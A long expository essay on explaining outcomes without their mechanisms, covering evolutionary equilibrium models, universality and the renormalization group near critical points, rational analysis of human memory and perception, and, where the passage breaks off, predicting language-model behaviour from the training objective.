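Sober saw equilibrium explanations as an alternative to causal ones because they leave out the events that led to the outcome. Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, thinks Sober misunderstands causal explanations, which should include only what makes a difference to whether the outcome occurs. The path a population takes to equal numbers of males and females makes no such difference, so a good causal explanation should omit it and describe the forces in general terms.

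Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, keeps causes in the explanation in another way. On this account, the cause of today's even ratio is that the past population was never all male or all female, and Fisher's argument explains why that was enough. Skow compares a rock that hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second because somebody dropped it from one metre, where the law of falling bodies explains why the height matters. This preserves the word "cause", but hardly anyone who wondered about the sex ratio would feel enlightened to hear that there had always been some males and some females. Almost everything people find illuminating is in Fisher's argument, which Skow counts as the answer to a further question.

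Rice's stronger objection is that optimality models misrepresent causes as well as leaving out the path to equilibrium. They typically treat the population as infinite, inheritance as perfect and the environment as constant, much as minimal models in physics deliberately omit molecular details. A trade-off also isn't an event that causes anything. Rice argues that to intervene on Parker's trade-off, an experimenter would apparently have to change the principle that time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

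In 2007 Jaakko Kuorikoski proposed a causal reading on which a condition is a cause if changing it would shift the equilibrium. This reading doesn't depend on the path the system took to equilibrium or on a force pushing it there. Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* illustrates it with a cup of coffee that has stood for hours in an office at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The coffee is at 70 degrees too, however hot it was at first. Changing its starting temperature would have made no difference, but changing the room's temperature would have, so on this reading the room's temperature is a cause.

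The examples above fit this reading well. An experimenter can put one, two or ten wasps on a host and watch the proportion of sons rise. Spreading the dung further apart would lengthen a dung fly's search. On the exponential curve used earlier, doubling the 156 minutes would move the best duration from 41 minutes to about 50. Rice's example seems impossible to manipulate only if manipulating it means removing the limits on the fly's time, which nobody can do, rather than changing how long searching takes.

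Suárez and Deulofeu (2019), in *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, reject Kuorikoski's reading for a different case, a model of how bacteria such as *Helicobacter pylori* persist in the human body for life. They argue that any change that removed the equilibrium would produce a different system, so we could learn nothing from it about why the original was stable. That may be right for a model whose only outcomes are persistence and collapse, but it doesn't apply to the wasps, because adding a second mother moves the brood from one equilibrium to another without making it a different kind of system.

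Rice accepts that an optimality model shows how the outcome would change if the constraints were different, and denies only that this dependence has to be causal. For predicting a sex ratio, whether the dependence is causal matters little compared with which details can safely be left out. Strevens says that a model may distort whatever makes no difference to the outcome, which is sound advice but hard to apply in advance. How a species passes on its Y chromosome makes no difference to Fisher's prediction in most populations, but a mutation can appear whose effect on the sex ratio depends on it. A biologist can't foresee this from the parents' problem and can only discover it by examining the chromosomes.

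## Fluids and magnets at the critical point: why different materials behave alike

Fisher's argument works for most species, but it doesn't show which genes could upset the prediction. Physicists studying fluids and magnets near a critical point can calculate which details of a material will affect the outcome. Near that point, materials with very different microscopic make-up show identical large-scale behaviour, which physicists call universality. They explain it using the renormalization group, a method for describing a system at larger and larger scales.

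### Adding up independent quantities

Details can stop mattering even when random quantities are just added together. For example, a person might wait for 100 buses, with independent waits that each follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and very long ones are rare. A graph of single waits is lopsided, but a graph of many totals, each the sum of 100 waits, is close to a symmetrical bell curve.

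Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis compares the weight of its tails with a bell curve's. Both are zero for a bell curve. If X is the difference between one wait and the average wait, and σ is the standard deviation, the skewness is E[X³]/σ³, where E stands for the average. For two independent waits,

E[(X + Y)³] = E[X³] + 3E[X²]E[Y] + 3E[X]E[Y²] + E[Y³]

The middle terms vanish because E[X] and E[Y] are zero, so the expected third powers add. For N waits, they sum to N × E[X³]. The standard deviation of the total is √N × σ, and its cube is N√N × σ³. Skewness is the first quantity divided by the second, so it falls as 1/√N. A similar calculation with fourth powers shows that excess kurtosis falls as 1/N. An exponential wait has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so the total of 100 waits has a skewness of 0.2 and an excess kurtosis of 0.06.

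This calculation does not depend on the exponential shape. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* sets out the full result, the central limit theorem, which requires only that the quantities be independent, share one distribution and have a finite variance.

Some distributions don't have a finite variance. Suppose a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall flashes towards it in random directions. The spots of light follow a Cauchy distribution. Half of them land within a metre of the point nearest the lamp, but a few land very far away. The average position of 100 spots has the same distribution as the position of one, so averaging doesn't reduce the spread. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, showed that changing how one rescales the sum leads to a family of limits, the Lévy stable laws, of which only the bell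 curve has a finite variance.

The limit also depends on whether we add the quantities or take the largest. In *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, Amir (2019) applied the same reasoning to the largest of many quantities, whose distribution can approach any of three types. If waits for buses are exponentially distributed, the longest of many waits follows a type that stays lopsided however many buses there are, with a skewness of about 1.14.

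The simple proof also assumes that the waits are independent. If the same roadworks made all 100 waits identical, the total would be 100 times a single wait and its skewness would still be 2. Atoms in a magnet influence their neighbours, and near a critical point this influence links atoms very far apart, so the proof no longer applies.

### Critical points and exponents

When a liquid and its vapour are heated together under pressure, their densities move closer until, at the critical temperature, there is no difference between them. This happens at 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon, according to Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*. Just below the critical temperature Tc, the difference in density follows a power law:

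density difference ∝ |t|^β, where t = (T − Tc)/Tc

The number β is a critical exponent. If β is 0.326, getting ten times closer to the critical temperature reduces the density difference to about 47% of what it was.

A magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature too. If its atoms can point only in two opposite directions, the magnetisation vanishes with the same exponent as the density difference in a fluid. The regular arrangement of atoms in some alloys of two elements also vanishes with this exponent. Physicists call the vanishing quantity in each system its order parameter.

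Mean-field theory, an older approach, treats each atom as responding to the average of all the others. In the Soviet physicist Lev Landau's version, a magnet with magnetisation m has a free energy of roughly a t m² + b m⁴ near the critical point, where a and b are positive constants that depend on the material. The magnet settles where this energy is lowest. Below the critical temperature, t is negative and the minimum is at m² = a|t|/(2b), so m is proportional to the square root of |t|. The theory therefore predicts a β of 1/2 for every material, in any number of dimensions.

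The Ising model, which dates from the 1920s, places a "spin" that points up or down at each point of a grid. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree, so they tend to line up. The model's critical exponent β is exactly 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.326 in three. Rodriguez notes that physicists generally considered the model a failure as an account of magnetism, and that it contradicts the later quantum-mechanical explanation. It gives the right exponent even though it gets the mechanism of magnetism wrong.

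*Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* collects laboratory measurements of β for fluids and magnets. The table adds two later results. *Phase diagram and universality of the Lennard-Jones gas-liquid system* (Watanabe, Ito and Hu, 2012) simulates a fluid whose particles attract each other at a distance and repel each other close up. *Field-rigid Ising antiferromagnetism with giant spin-flip fields in Van der Waals UOTe* (2026) reports neutron measurements of a layered magnet.

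| System | β found | β from theory |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fluids | 0.324 and 0.341 | 0.326 |
| Mixtures of two liquids | 0.319 to 0.336 | 0.326 |
| Magnets with a single axis | 0.315 to 0.331 | 0.326 |
| Simulated Lennard-Jones fluid | 0.3285 | 0.326 |
| UOTe, a layered magnet | 0.1385 | 0.125 (two dimensions) |

The agreement isn't perfect. The fluid value of 0.341 has a stated error of only 0.002, and the fit for UOTe includes temperatures tens of degrees below the transition, much further from it than the theory strictly covers. But all the three-dimensional values are far from both 1/2 and 1/8.

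Theory is now much more precise than experiment. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, calculated two other exponents, η = 0.036297612 and ν = 0.62997097, which give β = 0.32642 by the formula β = ν(1 + η)/2. Their method, the conformal bootstrap, starts from the symmetries that a system has at its critical point, rather than from atoms or a grid, and rules out values that would make the theory inconsistent. Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues (2026), in *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model*, calculated the exponents using a different method and found a slight but systematic disagreement with the bootstrap, which they describe as the current benchmark.

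Bootstrap calculations usually involve rounding and test only a sample of possible values, so their bounds are not fully proven. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, addressed both problems and proved bounds, though much looser than the usual ones. They place η between 0.011 and 0.080 and ν between 0.565 and 0.690, which together imply that β is between about 0.29 and 0.37. The proof assumes conditions that physicists believe only the three-dimensional Ising model satisfies.

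### The renormalization group, step by step

The first step, coarse-graining, uses a method that the American physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966. Physicists divide the grid into small blocks and replace the spins in each block with a single spin that represents their average. The second step, rescaling, shrinks the grid until the new spins are as close together as the original ones were. This produces another grid of spins, but their interactions may have different strengths. Physicists then repeat both steps.

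A one-dimensional chain of spins shows how the strengths can change. Suppose the correlation between neighbours is 0.9, where 1 means they always agree. In a chain, spins two places apart have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, so removing every second spin leaves a chain whose neighbours have a correlation of 0.81. Repeating this gives 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Any starting value below 1 shrinks towards zero, so a chain with short-range interactions looks random on a large enough scale and cannot become a magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

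The successive values form a flow, and a fixed point is a state that the two steps leave unchanged. Saatsi and Reutlinger explain in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (2017) that the flow connects descriptions that share the same large-scale physics. It does not represent a change in the magnet over time.

Fixed points can be classified by their correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which spins influence one another. If each block is two spins wide, every round halves this length in units of the grid. The length must stay the same at a fixed point, so it has to be either zero or infinite. Zero corresponds to a magnet that looks completely random or completely aligned from a distance. *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations and a Rigorous Proof for Convergence* (2026) proves that the Ising model flows to such trivial fixed points whenever it is away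 from its critical point. An infinite correlation length corresponds to the critical point, where there are clusters of every size.

Near the critical fixed point, each round multiplies a parameter's small difference from its fixed-point value by a constant factor. The parameter is called relevant if the difference grows and irrelevant if it shrinks. Temperature is relevant, since a magnet slightly too hot or too cold looks further from critical at each larger scale. Two magnets that differ only in irrelevant parameters become more alike with every round, so they have the same exponents.

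The growth factors also give the value of β. By Chang and colleagues' figures, doubling the scale multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 3.005 and the rescaled magnetisation by 1.432. If magnetisation is proportional to |t|^β, 1.432 equals 3.005^β, so β = log 1.432 / log 3.005 = 0.326. Both factors are properties of the fixed point, so every material that flows near it has the same β.

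The bus example works the same way. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, treat adding quantities in pairs and dividing by √2 as a renormalization step. Each step multiplies the mean by √2, leaves the variance unchanged, divides the skewness by √2 and halves the excess kurtosis. The bell curve is the fixed point, and skewness and excess kurtosis are irrelevant because they shrink with each step.

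### What still matters

Three features of a material remain relevant to its exponents: its dimension, the symmetry of its order parameter and the range of its interactions.

Above four dimensions, each part has so many neighbours that fluctuations average out and the mean-field exponent of 1/2 is correct, as *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) explains. Below four dimensions, that value is wrong. The number of dimensions depends on how the parts connect, not on the shape of the sample. A solid block made of flat layers that don't affect one another counts as two-dimensional, which is why UOTe can have an exponent close to 1/8.

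Symmetry depends on which directions the spins can point in. If they can point in any direction in space, the material belongs to the Heisenberg class, for which β is about 0.367 in three dimensions. *Neutron scattering evidence for two-dimensionally coupled spin-dimerized antiferromagnetic lattice in α-Cu2P2O7* (2026) reports a value close to this for a copper compound. The spins in that compound align slightly more easily along some directions, but this effect is apparently too weak to change its class. The range of the forces matters because forces that weaken slowly with distance can link spins that are not neighbours.

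Someone who wants to predict a magnet's exponents therefore still has to know something about its mechanism, such as whether its layers interact. The calculation reduces what they need to know to a few facts, but those facts aren't enough to predict the critical temperature, which differs by almost 250 degrees between neon and xenon, or how close to it a fluid must be before the exponent appears. *Crossover behavior in He3 and Xe near their liquid-vapor critical point* describes two fluids that follow the Ising model only near the critical point and mean-field theory further away, and the distance at which this changes depends on the fluid.

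### Does irrelevance do the explaining?

Philosophers disagree about why such crude models explain anything. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that the explanation comes from showing that the differences between the model and real systems are irrelevant, not from the features they share. Their main example is a model in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Averaged over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the same profile as in a real fluid, although no real fluid is built like that. Batterman and Rice apply the same account to Fisher's sex ratio.

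Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, if the grid explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the grid, and no scientist would accept that. Second, Lange argues that flowing to the same fixed point is a common feature, so the account becomes the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. Third, Batterman and Rice require an explanation to show why different systems share their common features, but Lange replies that a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

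In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, so neither the grid nor the water has to explain the other. This answers the first objection but leaves open why one particular fluid behaves as it does. Rodriguez separates that question from the question of why a whole class of systems shares an exponent. To explain why xenon has a β of about 0.326, it is enough to say that xenon belongs to a class of three-dimensional systems with that exponent. Explaining why the whole class shares it takes the renormalization group. Lange's third objection seems right about the xenon question but wrong about the class question.

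McKenna answers the charge about common features by saying that "they flow to the same fixed point" explains little unless we know what the renormalization steps do. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Microscopic details stop mattering in both two and three dimensions, yet β is 1/8 in two dimensions and 0.326 in three. Their irrelevance can't explain this difference. The explanation has to cite a feature that the members of each class share, in this case their dimension. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger has also argued, against Batterman, that these explanations work by identifying what different systems have in common.

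Saatsi and Reutlinger emphasize how the exponents would change if other features of the system changed. They point out that mean-field theory already predicted that different materials would behave alike. It couldn't explain why the exponents vary with dimension, but the renormalization group can. Their reading fits the physics best because it covers both the details that don't affect the exponents and the features that do.

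It also helps with a puzzle about infinity. A correlation length can be infinite only in an infinite system, so no real magnet reaches the critical fixed point. Batterman takes the need for an infinite system as evidence that a theory of atoms alone can't explain critical behaviour. Saatsi and Reutlinger answer that a real magnet's flow passes close to the fixed point before turning away, and that physicists can use the fixed point to study this flow without assuming that anything in the magnet is infinite.

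Philosophers disagree about whether the explanation is causal. Reutlinger has argued that it isn't, because successive descriptions of the same fluid don't follow one another in time, as effects follow causes. Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, replies that each description still represents the interactions in the fluid, only at a coarser scale, much as a national map still shows the larger roads. In a 2018 paper, Alexander Franklin compared how well different versions of the renormalization group explain universality, but Sullivan thinks the choice of version makes no difference to whether the explanation is causal. Sullivan's reply answers the argument from timing, but it doesn't show that everything in the explanation is a cause.

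### How secure is the derivation?

Mean-field theory assumes from the start that local fluctuations are irrelevant, and so it wrongly implies that dimension is irrelevant too. The renormalization group instead lets physicists begin with many possible interactions and work out which ones become negligible at large scales.

The derivation is not yet a complete proof. Saatsi and Reutlinger acknowledge that physicists rely on approximations and plausibility arguments. The independence from small-scale details is described as a conjecture in a seminar announcement from the Rényi Institute (2026), which adds that mathematicians understand it reasonably well in two dimensions and in high dimensions but poorly in three. In *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance*, Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov (2025) used a computer to help prove that a range of two-dimensional systems flow to the high-temperature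 fixed point, but constructing critical fixed points in a similar way is still a goal. For three-dimensional fluids and magnets, confidence in universality therefore also rests on measurements and on the agreement between different methods of calculation.

The standard derivation also assumes equilibrium, which rules out particles that propel themselves, such as swimming bacteria. These particles can separate into dense and sparse regions even if they don't attract one another, and this separation also has a critical point. *Critical Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Three Dimensions is Consistent with Ising Universality* (2025) reports simulations in which β was close to the Ising value. Two earlier studies in two dimensions had found values clearly different from the Ising value of 1/8.

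## Human memory and perception: predicting behaviour from the task

Physicists can calculate which details of a magnet stop mattering at large scales. Psychologists have no such calculation for the brain. When they leave out the mechanism, they usually assume that behaviour is close to optimal, as John Anderson did in rational analysis, which he set out in 1990. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science breaks the method into six steps:

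1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment in which it has to achieve them.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this behaviour with the results of experiments.
6. If the two disagree, revise and try again.

Anderson was reacting against psychologists' habit of drawing mechanisms from "an infinite grab bag" and justifying them only by their fit to a few experiments (quoted in Fleig-Goldstein, 2026, *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*). Researchers can't observe a mental process directly, but they can count how often things happen in the world.

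### Why people forget

Forgetting can be useful because a person with a huge stock of memories can't have them all ready at once. It's best to keep ready the ones they are most likely to need. Let p be the probability that a particular memory is the one the person needs now, C the effort of considering it and G the gain from finding the right one. A search should then take memories in order of p, highest first, and stop once pG falls below C. If G is 50 times C, the search should ignore any memory with less than a 2% chance of being the right one.

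To find out how this probability depends on past use, Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, would ideally have followed people around and noted every demand on their memories. They used three written records instead:

- The first was two years of *New York Times* headlines. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to recall who that is before deciding whether to read on.
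- The second was a collection of speech to children, in which each word requires the child to recall its meaning.
- The third was almost five years of Anderson's own electronic mail, where each message was a reason to recall something about its sender.

They took stretches of 100 days, or 100 utterances for speech, and checked which words or senders appeared on the 101st. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day. The chance was about nine-tenths of the past proportion for mail and about three-quarters for speech, because new senders and new words kept arriving.

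The time since an item last appeared mattered too, and here the comparison with human memory is more interesting. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how much effort he saved when he relearned lists of nonsense syllables after a delay. Anderson and Schooler found that his savings, as a percentage, closely follow

savings = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

where T is the delay in hours. This gives 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Many psychologists had expected memories to decay like radioactive atoms, losing the same fraction in each unit of time. But if savings fell by a third every day, practically nothing would remain after a month.

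All three records follow a power function. In the headlines, the odds that a word would reappear fell as T^(−0.73), so a gap ten times longer cut the odds to just under a fifth. The exponent was −0.77 for speech and −0.83 for mail.

A third pattern had been harder for theorists of memory to explain. In an experiment that Arthur Glenberg published in 1976, people studied an item twice and later took a test. They did better on a test soon afterwards if the two study sessions had been close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions had been far apart. Words that appeared in the headlines exactly twice in 100 days showed the same reversal in their chance of appearing again. This makes sense for news, because a name that appears twice in one week and then not for a month probably belongs to a story that is over, while one that appeared twice a month apart may soon appear again.

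The curves for memory and the environment have the same shape but very different exponents, 0.126 for Ebbinghaus's savings and 0.73 or more for the records. Anderson and Schooler had predicted only the shape. Their argument for retrieval times shows why. Suppose most memories have very low odds of being useful now, and the number with odds x falls as x^(−k). If the search starts with the highest odds, the time to reach a memory with odds q depends on how many memories are ahead of it, which is proportional to q^(−(k − 1)). With k = 2, halving a memory's odds doubles the time. So if the odds fall as a power of the delay, retrieval time rises as a power of the delay, but with an exponent that depends on k. Anderson and Schooler conceded that the match between memory and environment could be a coincidence. The reversal in Glenberg's experiment makes coincidence harder to believe, since it is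 a strange pattern for two unrelated things to share.

The predictions are the same whether the brain searches its memories one by one or, as Anderson and Schooler preferred, works on many at once and gives more resources to the ones more likely to be needed. But they do assume that remembering uses some resources. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* compares an organism without limits to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who forgets nothing, and points out that such an organism would have no reason to make some memories less available than others. The demand for articles in a newspaper's digital archive follows much the same pattern as the demands on its readers' memories, yet old articles remain available because storing and searching them takes so few resources.

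The early records were too small to predict the exact results of memory experiments. In *The environmental basis of memory* (2023), Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with tweets and Reddit comments, and the two sources gave very similar statistics. None of the existing mathematical models of memory that they tried predicted these statistics well. A new model, based on one that Anderson helped develop in 1989, did better both on the online data and on a wide range of memory experiments. It depends heavily on the span of time over which an item occurs, a factor the researchers noticed only when they studied the online data, so studying the environment improved their theory of human memory. *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory* applies the same approach to chimpanzees.

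### Combining sight and touch

Perception researchers have their own version of rational analysis. They compare people's performance with that of an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the information available in a task. Ernst and Banks (2002) did this for people who judged the height of a ridge by sight and touch at the same time.

Each sense gives an estimate with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and no height is likelier than another beforehand, the best combined estimate is a weighted average. The weight for sight is

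w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors for sight and touch. Touch gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Each sense therefore counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. The combined estimate has a variance of

σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch. The inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. If the ridge looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, the best estimate is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 mm. Its variance is 0.8 mm², so its standard deviation is 0.89 mm, a little better than sight alone. A simple average of the two senses would have a standard deviation of 1.12 mm, so a person who weighted them equally would do worse than one who ignored touch.

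In the experiment, observers saw a simulated ridge through stereo glasses and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. Ernst and Banks could make the picture less reliable by scattering the depths of its dots. They first tested each sense alone. By touch, people could detect a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height. By sight, the figure ranged from 4% with a clear picture to 20% with the noisiest one. Putting these numbers into the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest.

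Next, the observers used both sight and touch to compare ridges whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm with ridges whose two heights agreed. As the picture got noisier, their judgements moved from the seen height towards the felt height, much as the formula predicted. Their precision with both senses was also close to the prediction. Older experiments had found that sight overrides touch, and the formula explains why this happens when sight is much more reliable.

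The precision matters because a cruder strategy could produce the same average judgements. Someone who relied on sight alone in 80% of trials and touch alone in the other 20% would also show weights of 0.8 and 0.2. But with the standard deviations above, their judgements would have a standard deviation of at least 1.26 mm instead of 0.89 mm.

Only four people took part, a small sample even for this kind of experiment. But Ernst and Banks derived their predictions entirely from the trials with one sense, so they had nothing left to adjust to fit the combined results. They also suggested how neurons could produce this behaviour without calculating any variances. If one group of neurons responds to the seen height and another to the felt height, multiplying their responses gives a peak closer to the peak of whichever group has the sharper response.

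The formula is the right answer only if both senses are measuring the same object, because averaging the heights of two different objects would be useless, however precise the result. None of the observers noticed any conflict between the height they saw and the height they felt. If a ridge looked 55 mm tall but felt twice that, a sensible observer would suspect a mistake and ignore one of the senses, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might do so. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) noted that the experiments that had found nearly optimal combination presented the visual and touch signals in the same place.

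### Can such models fit anything?

Ernst and Banks assumed that no height was likelier than another. Many other models in this tradition do include prior beliefs, and combine them with the evidence by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of a hypothesis, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) illustrates Bayes' rule with a blood test that detects 99.5% of lung cancers and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of cancer is 33% if one patient in 200 has the disease, and 98% if one in three does.

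The best judgement therefore depends heavily on the prior, and Bowers and Davis argue that researchers too often choose it to suit their data. Their main example from perception concerns the speed of moving objects, which tend to look slower when contrast is low, as in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss and colleagues explained this as a good guess from poor evidence, given the assumption that most things move slowly, though they acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for that assumption. Later experiments found that at higher speeds, low contrast can make objects look *faster*. Two researchers then replied that a different prior that rose at high speeds would fit that result too.

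Researchers can also adjust the goal they assume people are pursuing. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues argued in 2009 that jumping early is optimal because goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal when they stood still than when they dived the wrong way. That may well be true, but researchers would also have called it optimal if goalkeepers had waited, so we can't predict what goalkeepers will do from the claim that they behave optimally.

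Marcus and Davis (2013; a different Davis) added that researchers also choose which tasks to report. They argued that several probabilistic models often apply to the same task but only some fit the data, and that published models sometimes depend on false assumptions.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a broader complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They compared the approach to behaviourism, the movement in psychology that refused to discuss processes inside the head, and argued that ignoring those processes throws away evidence that could rule models out. Two models that predict the same choices, for example, may differ in their predictions about reaction times or brain activity. This criticism is close to the mechanists' demand that a model's variables correspond to real parts, but Jones and Love's reason for it is practical. They also objected that researchers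 seldom measure the environments to which they say people have adapted. That objection doesn't apply to the work on memory, because Anderson and Schooler did measure the environment.

Other critics doubt that behaviour is close to optimal. In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the evidence on perceptual decisions and described eight kinds of departure from the optimum. People weight cues wrongly in some tasks, trade speed against accuracy badly, and report too much or too little confidence. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and build detailed models of what observers do. Ernst and Banks's result is therefore a success for one task, and researchers need to check whether it carries over to others.

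Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that they had rarely wanted to show that people are optimal. In their view, a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about what problem people are solving. Once researchers state the goal, the prior beliefs and the evidence, the best solution follows. An experiment showing that people behave differently would refute that particular model, but no single result can refute the general approach. They say the same is true of the theory of evolution or the germ theory of disease.

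They also pointed out that rival approaches have as much freedom. Someone who builds a neural network model of word recognition has to choose its architecture, learning rule and training data, and few readers question those choices. Bayesian modellers at least have to state their assumptions. *The imaginary fundamentalists* (Chater, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) had made a similar reply to Jones and Love, denying that anyone held the extreme position they attacked.

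Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that a model's success is at best weak evidence about the problem people are solving, because another set of priors would probably fit the data just as well.

Bowers and Davis have the stronger argument in this exchange when researchers infer the prior or the goal from the same behaviour they want to explain. Their objection is much weaker when researchers measure the prior separately. In 2006, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum did this by asking people to predict everyday quantities and taking the priors from real statistics about those quantities. The flexibility of rival approaches is no defence for someone who wants to predict an outcome from the problem alone, because that person must describe the problem without relying on the outcome.

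Griffiths and colleagues' larger ambition for such models is to find laws that hold for "intelligent organisms of any kind, anywhere in the universe". Some researchers now apply rational analysis to artificial neural networks for much the same reason. A law that general can't rest on a prior chosen to fit the behaviour of human volunteers.

### Putting the cost of thinking into the problem

In many tasks, people can't compute the best solution. One example comes from Anderson's own analysis of how people sort things into categories. Ideally, to predict whether a new insect stings, a person would consider every possible way of grouping the insects seen so far and weight each grouping by its probability. But ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Anderson therefore assumed that people commit to the most probable grouping after each insect and consider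 only how to fit the next one into it.

Fleig-Goldstein reports that Adam Sanborn and colleagues found this shortcut arbitrary and tried a family of alternatives called particle filters. A particle filter keeps a fixed number of groupings, picked at random in proportion to their probability, and discards the rest. A filter with 100 groupings came fairly close to the ideal solution, but a filter with one matched people best. It also reproduced two peculiarities of human classification: the order in which people see examples affects how they classify them, and if the ideal solution gives one grouping a probability of 90% and another 10%, about 10% of people choose the second.

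Choosing in proportion to the probabilities lowers accuracy, which makes it look irrational. It gives the right answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, compared with 90% for always choosing the likelier grouping. Taking three random samples and going with the majority raises accuracy to about 88%. Whether the extra samples are worthwhile depends on how much time and effort they take and how much is at stake. Edward Vul and colleagues showed in 2009 that deciding on a single sample can be reasonable when a correct answer is worth little compared with the time and effort of sampling. One test of their explanation is whether people choose the likelier option more often when the stakes rise.

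Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out at length in 2020, treats limits on time, memory and computation as part of the problem. Researchers work out the best use of these limited resources, rather than the best behaviour if there were no limits. Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that such limits shape human decisions, but he didn't assume that people make the best use of what they have.

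Anderson had deliberately allowed only the limits that any real thinker must obey, such as the impossibility of a calculation that would outlast the universe. He feared that further assumptions about hidden limits would bring back the grab bag. His fear was reasonable, because a researcher who can't explain a mistake by changing the prior or the goal can now explain it by assuming another limit.

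Fleig-Goldstein defends the method by comparing it with astronomy after Newton. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept the law of gravitation, looked for another body pulling on the planet, and discovered Neptune. Similarly, a gap between people's behaviour and the optimum can reveal a limit that nobody knew about. Thomas Icard, for instance, found in simulations that keeping two groupings improves performance only slightly over keeping one. If people who keep only one are still making the best use of their resources, the burden of keeping a second must be equivalent to more than about 1–2% of the difference in reward between a right and a wrong prediction.

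Astronomers confirmed that Neptune existed by seeing it through a telescope, but nobody has yet confirmed Icard's cost by other means. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. It did not exist, and a new theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Fleig-Goldstein describes using Icard's cost to improve predictions elsewhere as a task for future research.

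Cvetomir Dimov, Anderson and Shawn Betts (2024) first measured how precisely people could control their movements in simple tasks. They then assumed that each person made the best choices available to someone with that precision, and used the measurements and this assumption to predict differences in how people played a fast video game. Ernst and Banks's experiment was convincing because it used the same strategy, measuring each person's limits in one task to predict their behaviour in another.

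An account like this is only partly independent of the implementation. Icard argues that the organs an animal thinks with are part of the environment to which its thinking adapts, so including their limits only completes the description of the problem. That is a fair way to describe it, but it narrows the predictions to systems that have the same task and face similar trade-offs between time, memory and errors. Neurons and silicon chips could still behave alike if their trade-offs matched, but finding out whether they do requires studying both. A computer that could keep 100 groupings with little extra time or memory would have no reason to pick the unlikely one, as one person in ten does.

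## Language models: predicting behaviour from the training objective

Psychologists who explain behaviour by its purpose first have to infer that purpose, such as what human memory is for, and critics suspect some researchers of choosing whatever goal fits their data. But the developers of a language model wrote its training objective themselves, which is what attracts Ku and colleagues to the computational level. Researchers can use the objective to make predictions before running any tests, so they have less room to redefine the problem to fit the results.

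The training objective is only part of the problem a language model solves. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) adapted Anderson's description of a problem as a goal, an environment and a set of computational limits. For a language model, the goal is to predict the next word, the environment is text from the internet, and the limits are those of a neural network. Many developers keep their training text private, so McCoy and colleagues used public collections of web text to estimate how common various tasks were.

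### Probable and improbable answers

Suppose someone asks a model to decode a secret message. The best answer is the output with the highest probability given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

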